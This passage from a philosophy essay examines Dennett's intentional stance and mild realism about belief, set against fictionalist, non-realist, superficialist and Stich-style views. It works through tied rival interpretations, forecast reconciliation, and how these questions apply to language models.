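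Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprinted essay from the early 1980s, explains why this mattered so much to Dennett. People can be responsible for what they do only if they have beliefs and desires, and Dennett didn't want a laboratory result to be able to show that nobody is responsible for anything. That is a motive for the view rather than evidence for it. *Posłajko on belief similarities and belief causation* (2025) takes a position in between. It denies that successful prediction establishes inner states with content, but argues that such success does reveal something about the mind's architecture, namely its logical and syntactic structures.

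On Dennett's reading, Rorty would explain the success of attributing beliefs by agreement among the people who do it, who also encourage one another to think that it works. Dennett replied that astrologers also have an elaborate system and a loyal following, but that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Sailors off the coast of Maine do better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, obviously because the chart is accurate.

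The reply works when someone outside the game can check the result, such as whether there is a car in the drive. It is weaker when interpretations can be checked only against other interpretations, as when friends agree that somebody was "really" jealous. People also help to make predictions about themselves come true. Dennett observed that someone who announces a desire, and keeps his word, acquires an interest in satisfying exactly that desire. Part of the pattern therefore depends on the players, though an outsider could still make money by betting on it.

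Churchland accepted that talk of beliefs predicts behavior well but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would abandon the old one, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett called this a hunch. A more detailed description of the brain is bound to predict some of what looks like noise from the intentional stance, but a description neuron by neuron is hardly shorter than a complete record, and no one could use it to decide whether a friend will come to a party. Elimination therefore isn't inevitable, but a vocabulary somewhere between neurons and beliefs could still be both usable and more accurate. Researchers who study language models are better placed to look for one than neuroscientists, since they can record every activation.

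Dennett was once closer to Churchland than his line of five positions suggests. Stich reports that in the 1970s Dennett called himself an eliminative materialist about beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. He wanted to replace the messy everyday notion with a cleaner one that kept everything worth caring about.

### Belief as make-believe

Fictionalism appeals to people who find Churchland's arguments persuasive but can't live by his conclusion. As *Mental fictionalism* (2022) roughly describes the dilemma, if neuroscience supports nothing like beliefs, everything people say about them seems to be false, but nobody can seriously treat it all as a mistake. A fictionalist can keep talking about beliefs without claiming that they exist as inner objects.

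In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon argues that the picture of the mind as an inner world of representations is a fiction. People speak of holding, storing and losing beliefs as if they were inner objects, but, as Toon adds in *Minds, materials and metaphors* (2021), they don't take the picture too seriously.

The standard objection to fictionalism is that it undermines itself, a problem known as "cognitive collapse". Pretending and imagining are mental states, so if mental states are fictions, nobody really pretends. Toon argues that a fictionalist can avoid the collapse. One possible reply is that pretending needn't involve an inner picture. When a child feeds a doll and hushes it, the pretending is visible in what the child does. But a fictionalist who says this has accepted that at least one attitude is a pattern in what people do, and then needs a reason for treating belief differently.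 The best reason is that the ordinary word "belief" is supposed to name something inside the head and the word "pretend" is not. That is a claim about what words mean, so it doesn't count against mild realism as a view about the facts.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) applies the idea of make-believe to chatbots. Philosophers have three common reasons for thinking that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. The words lack the right causal connection to things in the world, no speaker intends anything by them, and the program doesn't follow linguistic conventions, since it couldn't choose to break them. Yet people plainly learn things from chatbots. To reconcile the two, Mallory treats the output as a prop, an object that determines what the players in a game should imagine. A prop doesn't need an author. If natural cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three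 bears, people could still read and enjoy it.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged a few messages with it. He concluded that even brief contact with a computer could produce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory doubts that the secretary was deluded. If she had believed ELIZA was a person, she would have thought herself one of the first human beings to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more probably playing along, like a theatregoer who cries at a death on stage, and wanted privacy because she was typing about her personal life.

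Mallory's reading of the secretary is persuasive. Mallory reaches it by Dennett's method, comparing two interpretations by what else each would lead us to expect the secretary to do.

Make-believe can yield knowledge if the prop is reliable. People treat the marks on a pocket calculator as answers, although the calculator means nothing by them, and they learn the sum because the calculator's makers designed it so that the marks match correct arithmetic. Mallory restricted the account to the chatbots of 2023 and left open whether neural networks contain representations. The argument from intentions also relies on the premise that chatbots rarely have anything like intentions or beliefs, which a mild realist would first want to test by prediction.

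A chess player who treats a computer's goals as a fiction can't choose that fiction freely, the way a child can decide whether a doll is hungry or asleep. A player who pretends that the computer wants to lose will soon be losing the game. One fiction is useful and the other useless because of the pattern that Dennett calls real, so he and the fictionalist agree about the machine. They disagree about whether "it wants to win" literally states a fact about the machine or only conveys it through a fiction. The difference matters when something depends on the literal truth, as when one person accuses another of lying.

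### Existing without being real

Posłajko defends a kind of anti-realism without pretence in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. On this view, beliefs exist and sentences that attribute them can be true, but beliefs are not *natural properties*, the philosopher David Lewis's term for properties that mark genuine similarities between things. Zawidzki explains in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* how a category can exist without being real in this sense. Completely arbitrary collections exist, but no scientist has to treat them as kinds.

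Posłajko holds that the ordinary concept of belief has two layers. People reasonably attribute a belief based on what someone says and does, but they then tend to make the mistake of inferring a deep inner state that causes the behaviour. Posłajko therefore agrees with Churchland that everyday psychology contains an important error, but considers the error partial, so people can correct it and keep attributing beliefs.

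There is little evidence that ordinary people mistakenly treat beliefs as hidden inner causes. Posłajko's evidence is that people explain actions using the word "because", as in "she took an umbrella because she believed it would rain". Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, points out that a glass can break because it is fragile and a curve can get steeper because its equation is exponential, and neither explanation names a hidden inner cause. Posłajko replies that the causal reading is the simplest one for human action, but concedes that this is perhaps the riskiest part of the project. One critic cites anthropological studies of communities that manage well without attributing inner causes to one another. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, objects that Posłajko's grounds for saying that beliefs exist are also, by Posłajko's own definition, grounds for calling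 them real.

Schwitzgebel's *superficialism* is the view that whether something has a belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, and he counts Dennett as a superficialist. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act and react in certain ways, and anything with exactly those dispositions would be equally extraverted, whatever was going on in its brain. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of a friend who buys a pair.

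He also has a practical argument. Suppose we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us and said that creatures with the same dispositions but different insides merely "schmelieve" things. We would immediately want a third word for what the two groups share, because those shared dispositions are what we need to know about when we buy someone a birthday present or meet a stranger. We would then use the third word the way we use "belief" now.

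Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the things that make someone a believer, whereas none of Dennett's three claims requires it. For Schwitzgebel, a machine that behaves like a believer but experiences nothing is therefore at best an in-between case. For machines, he introduces *belief\** (with an asterisk), which requires only the right behaviour and the cognitive dispositions that go with it. It closely resembles what the philosopher David Chalmers calls quasi-belief. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it reliably outputs this when asked, relies on it in other answers, rarely contradicts it and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 met this standard for widely known facts but not in general. He expects that people will find the asterisk a nuisance and forget it, and that the word "belief"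 will change its meaning.

Schwitzgebel argues that Posłajko ought to welcome this, because if no deep fact fixes what belief is, people are free to extend the word in a useful direction. Posłajko already grants that the criteria people use for attributing beliefs are superficial, so the two mostly disagree about what ordinary speakers assume. Dennett doesn't need to settle that disagreement. He needs the similarities between believers to be objective, and the stockbroker example supports this, because the movements that would place the same order are alike in their effect on the market, whatever anyone assumes is going on in the broker's head.

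### Irrational believers

Haugeland's strict standard of rationality left no room for irrational beliefs, and Stich makes a similar objection to Dennett. He gives the example of an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. The astronaut might have made a slip in working out the setting by hand while the computer was down, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both are ordinary explanations, but an ideally rational agent would make neither mistake. If people have only the beliefs they *ought* to have, neither explanation makes sense, and neither does the psychology of reasoning errors.

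Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. On the *hard line*, we keep the ideal of rationality, look for a hidden belief or desire that would make sense of the mistake, and give up the intentional stance if there is none. People don't actually do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little change, they first assume that he isn't yet good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents.

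Dennett sometimes defended the ideal by arguing that evolution would favour creatures with true beliefs. Stich objects that natural selection favours useful beliefs, even false ones. An animal that falls ill after eating something may do best to treat all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is harmless.

The *soft line* starts from perfect rationality and then adds whatever failings the evidence supports. Dennett hesitated over this too, comparing it to a new rule of chess that would allow up to *k* illegal moves per game. But the comparison is poor, and his own definition of believing requires the soft line. The definition selects the most predictive interpretation, even if another would make the person look more rational. If "he forgets to carry the one" predicts the change the boy gives better than any interpretation on which he reasons perfectly, the boy has the mistaken belief.

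Stich preferred to drop the ideal of rationality. On his account, to say that someone believes *p* is to say that they are in an inner state similar to the one that would make *us* sincerely assert *p*. Because this measures others against ourselves, it explains why some failures seem ordinary and others incomprehensible. In Stich's example, a safety engineer named Oscar fails to see that his data imply a danger. Everyone excuses him, because the theorem that shows the danger had not yet been proved. His colleague Otto sees the red light and remembers that it means "evacuate", but doesn't give the order. Nobody would accept his explanation that it just never occurred to him.

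Stich's account measures others against ourselves, which works less well for systems whose mistakes are unlike ours. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then gave the correct atomic number, 27, but said that this was iron too. It then listed the elements in the right order and ended with cobalt. On Stich's account, we cannot comfortably say what such a system believes. Dennett would ask which interpretation best predicts its next answers. If several do equally badly, then on his view there is no fact about what it believes on this point. He thought that when and why there is no such fact is an objective matter.

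### The right behaviour with the wrong inside

A machine could hold a conversation by looking up everything said so far in an enormous table and printing the reply stored next to it. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example. If the stored replies are sensible, the machine is as predictable from the intentional stance as a person is, yet most people feel that it believes nothing.

Dennett accepted that believers could work differently inside. He described two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act just like a woman named Mary. Ruth has inner processes that closely model Mary's. Sally produces the same actions by quite different computations, though her delays and mistakes may not match Mary's. Dennett attributed Mary's beliefs to both robots. The lookup table is harder to accept as a believer because it seems to do no thinking.

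A test that looks only at behaviour still puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". Dennett's example of a thermostat with an eye, some knowledge of geography and responsibility for buying fuel suggests why. An eye that could detect only shivering people would be a simple gadget, but a general-purpose eye needs vast internal complexity. The device also has to combine facts. If it learns that it is in Winnipeg and that the month is December, it should conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. If someone moves it, it should notice and adjust.

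The constraint comes from combinatorial explosion. Dennett noted that making a system handle ten per cent more inputs tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The table is the extreme case because it needs a separate entry for every possible conversation. If only ten words make sense at each point, there are 10^100 possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Brains are finite and compact, so they must use some general method that extends to new cases. Language models are limited in the same way, because even trillions of stored numbers are far too few to hold a separate reply for every conversation. A model may well have memorised particular passages, however.

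This shows that no actual system is such a table. Block's defenders can answer that the table only needs to be conceivable. In a similar case, Schwitzgebel accepts that, on a behavioural view, a lump of balsa wood would think plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who thinks so. Bennett's *unity condition* doesn't exclude the table either. Under this condition, we can attribute beliefs and desires only where they unify behaviour that has no simpler common description. An animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the condition, because that simpler description covers its behaviour. The table meets it, since its replies have nothing in common except that they make sense.

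Dennett himself seems to have been drawn to an inner condition. He conceded that discovering some people were organic puppets, remotely controlled by Martians, would upset our view of them as believers. Stich seized on this, since the puppets are as predictable as anyone else. A mild realist can answer that the most predictive interpretation would attribute the attitudes to the Martians, because the puppets' behaviour would change whenever the Martians' plans did. That answer doesn't help with the table, because no one controls it.

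Mild realists can add some inner conditions without giving up their view, but not others. *AI Wellbeing* reports a distinction between *pure* interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough for having beliefs, and *supplemented* interpretationism, on which it is enough only if certain background conditions hold. Someone who adds the condition that the system must not work by looking up whole conversations has adopted a supplemented version. Interpretation still determines which beliefs a system has, though behaviour alone no longer determines whether it has any. Someone who requires a separate inner state for each belief has instead adopted Fodor's view. Mild realists have little reason to go that far just to exclude a lookup machine that nobody could build.

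### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought it implied that beliefs have no causal powers. If neurons move the muscles and a belief is only a pattern in the resulting behavior, the belief seems to cause nothing.

Dennett replied with the example of a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". The sign would draw a crowd better in New York or in Tokyo depending on how reliably it made people in each city believe that lunch is free. We would learn more about the size of the crowd by changing the sign's meaning than by changing its colour or typeface. To predict or control the crowd, we should therefore consider what passers-by will come to believe.

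He concluded that, in general, whoever finds such a predictive pattern has thereby found a causal power, a difference in the world that makes a later difference which people can test by manipulation. Prediction alone would not be enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Changing what people believe about lunch, however, does change how many of them come in, whether they hear the news from a sign, the radio or a friend. Their neurons are at work in every case, but these routes start with quite different effects on the eyes and ears and still lead people to the same belief.

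A subtler worry is that the explanation is circular. If believing that lunch is free consists in a pattern of behaviour, and walking into the restaurant is part of that pattern, then explaining the walking by the belief seems to mean explaining it partly by itself. But the pattern includes much more than walking in. Someone who believes that lunch is free may also leave his wallet at the office, tell a colleague and protest when the waiter brings a bill. Citing the belief connects his walking in with all of these, and anyone who knows about the belief can predict the protest before the bill arrives.

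## When two good interpretations disagree

According to mild realism, a person believes whatever the most predictive interpretation of her behaviour attributes to her. If two interpretations tie as the most predictive and only one includes a certain belief, this definition doesn't settle whether she has it. A critic may then suspect that mild realism is really instrumentalism, the view that attributing beliefs is only a tool for predicting behaviour.

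Dennett began with a simpler disagreement, in which Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones predicts a plain bar code and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that fails only 5 per cent of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones answers that his is much easier to calculate, so he can place more bets and is getting just as rich. Animals make similar trade-offs. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

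Brown's pattern contains Jones's and gives more accurate predictions to anyone who can spare the effort, so the two are not yet tied. A tie requires two patterns that are about equally accurate and equally easy to use but lead to different bets.

### Ella

Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on the general shape of her beliefs and desires, which might include her opinion that she should get her queen out early in chess. But they idealise her in slightly different ways, so their predictions sometimes differ. These differences are usually minor, as when they disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster. On one occasion, however, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

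Suppose she does. Dennett denied that this would show that Brown understood her and Jones did not. Jones attributes the failed prediction to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting her dinner order. Each has been right in some of their disagreements over the years, and there may be no pattern in who was right that would help either of them improve. In that case, Dennett held, Ella's behaviour contains two different and equally real patterns, and no deeper fact determines which one captures her real beliefs.

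He thought that events could show an interpretation to be wrong. An interpreter might insist that Ella never wanted to die and that some fantasy, which would itself need explaining, made her mistake the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. That defence is too absurd to accept. Jones has to admit that his scheme failed and hope that it does better next time.

The example is less convincing than it could be, because an intention to kill oneself usually affects other behavior, such as whether someone makes plans for the summer, answers letters or keeps a dentist's appointment. Two interpreters who disagree about the intention should therefore disagree about many smaller things beforehand, which would give them a chance to find out who is right. A lasting tie is easier to imagine if Ella's decision is sudden, or if the interpreters disagree about something that affects less of her life.

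### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Dennett and Davidson took the problem of rival interpretations from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and a native speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit equally well, since wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one. She could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes would fit both translations.

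The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine thought Chomsky had missed the distinction between *underdetermination*, where the evidence leaves several theories open, and *indeterminacy*, where there is no fact for the evidence to reveal. Quine argued that even someone who had settled on a complete theory of the physical world could translate the speaker in more than one way. Since he held that physical facts fix all the facts, he concluded that no translation is uniquely correct.

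Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate but thought this harmless. He compared it to temperature, which nobody thinks is unreal just because the same air is at both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. *A Defense of Derangement* quotes another of his comparisons, in which the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe how much someone values three options. Multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32 gives −17, −2 and 13, which describe the same values equally well. In both examples a formula converts one description into the other, so people who use different scales never disagree about anything they could test.

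No formula converts Brown's description of Ella into Jones's. Brown bets that she will kill herself and Jones bets that she won't, so one of them will lose. Dennett rejected the analogy for this reason. He thought the two schemes were more like rival descriptions of a noisy frame that differ over which dots belong to the pattern and which are noise.

Two interpretations can also make the same predictions but attribute different beliefs. In one of Davidson's examples, a speaker calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take her to mean green and to believe, correctly, that emeralds are green, or take her to mean blue and to believe, wrongly, that emeralds are blue. Davidson thought that either would do if the interpreter kept to it, although in practice a few questions about the color of the sky and the lawn would probably decide between them. In a similar example from Dennett, two people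 agree on everything a machine will do but think it is running different programs. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. He said that the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

### Ninety per cent each

Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 predictions about Ella, always choosing between two possibilities. Both are right on 850 and both are wrong on 50. They disagree on the remaining 100, and each is right on 50 of those. So each is right 900 times, or 90 per cent of the time.

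The tie lasts only if nothing predicts who will be right when Brown and Jones disagree. Suppose Brown is right in 40 of the 50 disagreements about what Ella does when she is alone, and Jones is right in 40 of the 50 about what she does in company. Their totals are the same as before, but anyone can now do better by following Brown when she is alone and Jones when she is not. This third scheme gets 80 of the 100 disputed predictions right, and 930 of all 1,000. It may also make psychological sense, for example if Ella hides her despair from other people. Because it predicts better than either Brown's or Jones's interpretation, according to mild realism Ella has the beliefs that the third scheme includes.

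The third scheme must improve predictions enough to justify its extra rules. An ideal code needs about 469 bits to record the errors of a scheme that is right on 90 per cent of 1,000 predictions, and about 366 bits for one that is right on 93 per cent. So the third scheme shortens the overall description only if its extra rules take fewer than about 103 bits. It must also work on new cases, because anyone who searches 100 past disagreements for long enough will find some rule that matches which scheme was right in each.

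An even score can also be luck. If Brown and Jones were equally good, 100 disagreements would usually split between 40–60 and 60–40. If Brown's scheme would win 55 per cent of them in the long run, it would take about 400 disagreements, and so about 4,000 predictions, for his advantage to stand out clearly from chance. The record of 1,000 predictions therefore shows underdetermination but not indeterminacy, which would require the tie to continue however long the record became.

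A mathematical result seems to show that two good interpretations can't disagree substantially. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove that two models cannot disagree substantially if they are equally accurate and impossible to improve. Their method finds a large group of cases in which the two models' average forecasts differ, compares those averages with what happened, and corrects a model that was wrong. Every correction makes that model more accurate, so the process must end, and when it does the models agree about nearly every case.

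Brown and Jones can both be corrected like this. Suppose each is 90 per cent confident in every prediction. When they disagree, each is right only half the time, so both would do better to give even odds. Roth and colleagues measure accuracy by *squared error*, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction at 90 per cent confidence has a squared error of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while even odds give 0.25 either way.

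| Forecaster | Right | Wrong | Even odds | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Jones | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Even odds wherever they disagree | 850 | 50 | 100 | 74 |
| Brown when Ella is alone, Jones in company | 930 | 70 | 0 | 66 |

Unlike the last forecaster, the one who offers even odds doesn't need a regularity that may not exist. She is a better gambler than Brown or Jones, although she knows no more than they do about which way Ella will go. But she has no rival interpretation of Ella, because she attributes neither intention to her on the disputed points. Roth and colleagues explain that ties between equally accurate models arise when the models must belong to a restricted class, and that their corrected model may fall outside that class. Interpretations that treat Ella as a rational agent with beliefs and desires form such a class, so Dennett's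 tie can survive the theorem.

Someone might try to turn even odds into an interpretation by saying that Ella is torn. That would also make predictions, for instance that she will hesitate, ask for advice or change her mind. It is a better interpretation than Brown's or Jones's if she does these things, but not if she always acts decisively, sometimes as Brown predicts and sometimes as Jones predicts.

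A method from outside psychology could also break the tie. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book by Dennett, mentions a technique for building the smallest model that captures all the predictive power available in a signal. When the review appeared, no one had proved that only one such model exists. Even if there is only one, its parts need not correspond to anything Ella believes or wants.

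### Does mild realism collapse?

The argument that it does can be set out in four steps:

1. Some systems have two best interpretations, which attribute incompatible attitudes.
2. No further fact about such a system makes one of the interpretations correct.
3. So the choice between them depends on the observer's purposes.
4. So sentences that attribute attitudes state no facts about the system.

Dennett accepted the first three. He wrote that the choice would be "up to the observer" and rest on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds".

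An obvious objection to the second step is that Ella could tell us what she intends. Some of Quine's critics, including John Searle, object that his view leaves people with no special authority about what they themselves mean. A mild realist can give Ella's word great weight, since people who sincerely announce an intention usually act on it. But her answers are also part of the behaviour that Brown and Jones have to predict. If their schemes still tie after they have counted everything she says, her word cannot break the tie. It would also not be so strange if she might be unable to settle the question, since people are often unsure whether they really mean to do something.

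The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A sailor's destination affects which chart he buys but not the depth of the channel. Dennett made a similar point in 1981, when he wrote that if two rival schemes are about equally good, and better than any others, that is itself an objective fact. Two patterns can both be present. Brown's 90 per cent is as much a fact about Ella as Jones's is, while an astrologer who gets 50 per cent has found no such pattern. The fourth step also generalises from some attributions to all of them, but a tie between interpretations over one intention gives no reason to doubt that Ella believes she has a sister.

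The tie is compatible with the claim that the intentional stance's success is objective, but it is a problem for the further claim that to believe something is to have a most predictive interpretation that includes that belief. This definition fails when two interpretations tie for most predictive, and mild realists need to say what happens in that case.

They can say that Ella has exactly the attitudes that all the best interpretations share, and that where those interpretations differ, there is no fact about which attitudes she has. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who arrives at the office and realises that he has left his keycard at home. He believes that he left it at home, but many more specific propositions might also describe his belief, such as that it is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket. Perhaps there is no fact about which of these he believes.

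In the worked example, Brown and Jones make the same prediction in 900 cases and disagree in the other 100. Their shared predictions are right in 850 of the 900 cases, or 94.4 per cent, so someone who makes only those predictions is more reliable than either of them. The observer's purposes make no difference to the shared predictions.

However, two interpreters can make the same predictions while attributing different attitudes. Brown and Jones may both predict that Ella will take an umbrella, but Brown thinks she will take it because she expects rain, and Jones because she likes how it looks. They attribute no common belief about the weather. If this happened often, the shared core might contain few beliefs even though the interpreters nearly always made the same predictions. Defenders of this reply need the best interpretations to agree about most attitudes, and only a close look at a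 particular system can show that they do.

They also have to say which interpretations count as best. If only the single best interpretation counts, one more correct prediction about dinner could settle whether Ella has the will to live. If close runners-up count too, they have to decide how close is close enough, and each interpretation they add can shrink the core. But this only makes the boundary of the core vague. Some claims can still fall inside it, just as some people are tall even though there is no exact height at which people become tall.

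On this reply, the core includes the claim that Ella either intends to kill herself or does not, because Brown and Jones both accept it. But the core includes neither the claim that she intends to nor the claim that she does not. Philosophers who treat vague words in the same way accept that a man with very little hair is either bald or not bald, even if there is no fact about which. This is strange, but much easier to accept than the view that there are no facts about attitudes at all.

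Another reply is that truth is relative to a scheme but still objective. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are objective. Similarly, Ella intends to kill herself relative to Brown's scheme but not relative to Jones's. Dennett allowed that two cultures with different interests might attribute quite different beliefs to one person, and that how well each way worked would still be a matter of fact.

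But anyone who knows the train's speed can calculate one of the passenger's speeds from the other, so this repeats the Fahrenheit analogy. Relative truth also does little to help a friend who wonders whether to call a doctor. The friend wants to know whether Ella intends to do it, but learns only that one of two good schemes includes the intention. Still, when the schemes disagree, each is right half the time, and an even chance is more than enough reason to call. People can agree about what to do without agreeing about the underlying attitude. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues extended the method for reconciling forecasts so that the models also agree on the best action in each case.

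Relative truth therefore adds little to the shared core. It records which attitudes remain open, and the core already leaves those open.

### How rare are ties?

In *True Believers*, Dennett argued that two radically different interpretations of a person will hardly ever be equally good. He called the possibility "practically negligible" and borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, the three-letter message XQZ could mean "cat", "dog" or "the", but a page of the same cipher will almost certainly have only one sensible reading. *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013) reproduces a later passage in which he calls this the cryptographer's maxim: whoever finds one solution has found the only one. An interpretation of a person has to fit a complicated brain, a body that constantly interacts with the world, and a long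 history, all at once.

The maxim rules out pairs of readings that have nothing to do with each other, but not pairs that differ in small ways. If ink has blotted a few words of a message, two readers may agree about the rest and fill in the blots differently, and a longer message won't necessarily settle the difference. Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella differ in this limited way. Dennett can consistently say that ties between wholly different interpretations are negligible and that local ties occur, but his argument for rarity covers only the first kind. The argument also doesn't automatically carry over from people to a language model, which produces vast amounts of text but has no body and no evolved needs.

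David Lewis went further than Dennett. He listed six constraints on interpreting a speaker. For example, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that give the speaker reasons for what he does, and should avoid needlessly complicated meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that if two radically different interpretations satisfied all six constraints perfectly, this would only mean that another constraint was missing. It makes sense to look for another constraint when two interpretations seem tied, because one often turns up. But Lewis's view can't prove that ties are impossible, because he would respond to every example by asking for another constraint. He also tolerated milder indeterminacy, and Ella's case may be no more than that.

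### When stances clash

Brown and Jones both take the intentional stance. Someone who takes the design stance towards the same system may predict something they both miss, which is a different kind of disagreement.

Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. Its owner may think it wants to make him believe something false. A trainer may say the dog has learned to whine because whining has got it into the garden before. The two accounts lead to different predictions if the owner makes it obvious that he doesn't believe the dog. A dog that was trying to create a false belief should give up or try something else, while a dog with a learned habit will probably go on whining. If it does go on, that suggests the trainer is right, so we don't have to treat the two accounts as equally good.

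In Dennett's terms, physical predictions "trump" design-stance predictions, which trump intentional ones. The more accurate predictions take more calculation. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics because Einstein's, though more accurate, also takes more calculation. Where the two theories differ, Einstein's is right, and engineers who ignore the difference don't think the two are equally good accounts of motion.

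A system can still have beliefs and goals when the design stance predicts its behavior better than a particular intentional interpretation does. The trainer's success counts against the claim that the dog wants to deceive its owner, but it fits well with the claim that the dog wants to go out and expects whining to get the door opened. Similarly, a player who learns from an engineer that a chess program overlooks a particular trap can still say that the program wants to win. In both cases, knowledge from the design stance leads to a better intentional interpretation. Attitudes become redundant only if a design-level description lets us predict everything we could predict by attributing them, with no more effort, as with the thermostat.

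### Looking inside and running it again

Dennett did not think that a look inside Ella's head would show that Brown was right. He conceded that in the last seconds or milliseconds before she acts, the evidence would swing sharply towards Brown. Someone with enough detail might even have predicted the act much earlier. But he argued that this person would have switched to the design or physical stance, which reveals details that neither interpreter could see and that both had agreed to treat as noise. Both interpreters also expect a brief warning of this kind before each of their failures, including Brown's.

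That answer is too quick if the inner evidence is available before the behaviour and keeps predicting it correctly. Suppose a brain scan each morning predicted which of the two interpretations would be right when they disagreed that day. There would then be a third scheme, just as there was when Ella's behaviour depended on whether she was alone. Whether it is a better *interpretation* depends on what the scan measures. If the scan detects a state that makes sense of her other actions as despair would, explaining why she cancels a holiday and stops answering letters, then the third scheme is a better interpretation. If the scan only measures a chemical whose level predicts the outcome but has no connection to anything else she thinks or wants, the scheme is a useful predictor but not a better interpretation.

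This fits Dennett's view of inner representations. In 1981 he wrote that an internal feature could be a representation only because of its role in regulating a system's behaviour. In the passage in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett*, he says that when indeterminacy threatens, more facts about behaviour and dispositions settle it, not "deeper" facts. On this view, we can use an inner state to decide between Brown and Jones if it shows what Ella would do in situations that have not arisen.

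Smith and colleagues give inner evidence slightly more weight. They suggest that an explicit inner representation of a proposition is perhaps enough for believing it, but is not required. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can rely on this tendency. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a fresh search of possible moves. So failing to find a matching inner state doesn't refute an interpretation.

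Ella lives her life once, so we can't learn most facts about what she would have done. But researchers can copy a language model, give every copy the same context and see what each one does. An example from Roth and colleagues shows what difference this makes. The chance of rain might be one half every day, or God might have chosen half of all days before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. Each day happens only once, so we can't tell from any record of the weather which is true.

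Suppose two interpretations of a model disagree about 100 contexts, and each is right in 50. Researchers can run the model 100 times in each context, with new random choices of words each time. If the model does the same thing on every run of a given context, something about the context determines the outcome, and researchers can look for what the 50 contexts that fit each interpretation have in common. If the runs of each context split about evenly, the outcome depends on the random choices, no interpretation could have predicted it, and it makes sense to report a probability. With people, it is often impossible to tell which of these two situations underlies a tie.

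Researchers would normally test whether a belief explains an action by changing one detail of the context and comparing the results. But Smith and colleagues warn that the new prompt may change the belief or start a role-play. Repeating the prompt exactly avoids this problem but shows only what happens in one context.

A copy of an AI system is in a way the best possible predictor of it, because given the same context and the same random choices, it should do exactly what the original does. People with a copy are in something like the position of Nozick's Martians, without having to do the calculations themselves. But a copy predicts behavior in one context at a time, and someone has to think of that context first. An interpretation covers situations that nobody has tried, so people with full access to a model still need one.

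Two interpretations of a model may remain equally good even with unlimited reruns and complete records of its activations. Two engineers might agree about everything a coding agent will do, including that it sometimes stops before a task is finished. One says it wants to finish but misjudges when it has finished. The other says it wants to save effort but sometimes works longer than it needs to. They should first look for a test, such as telling the agent that the work is incomplete and seeing whether it carries on. If they can adjust the rest of their interpretations to agree about the result of this and every other test, they disagree only about which of the agent's actions are mistakes. A mild realist should then say there is no fact about which of the two goals it has.

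## Whether language models show patterns of belief

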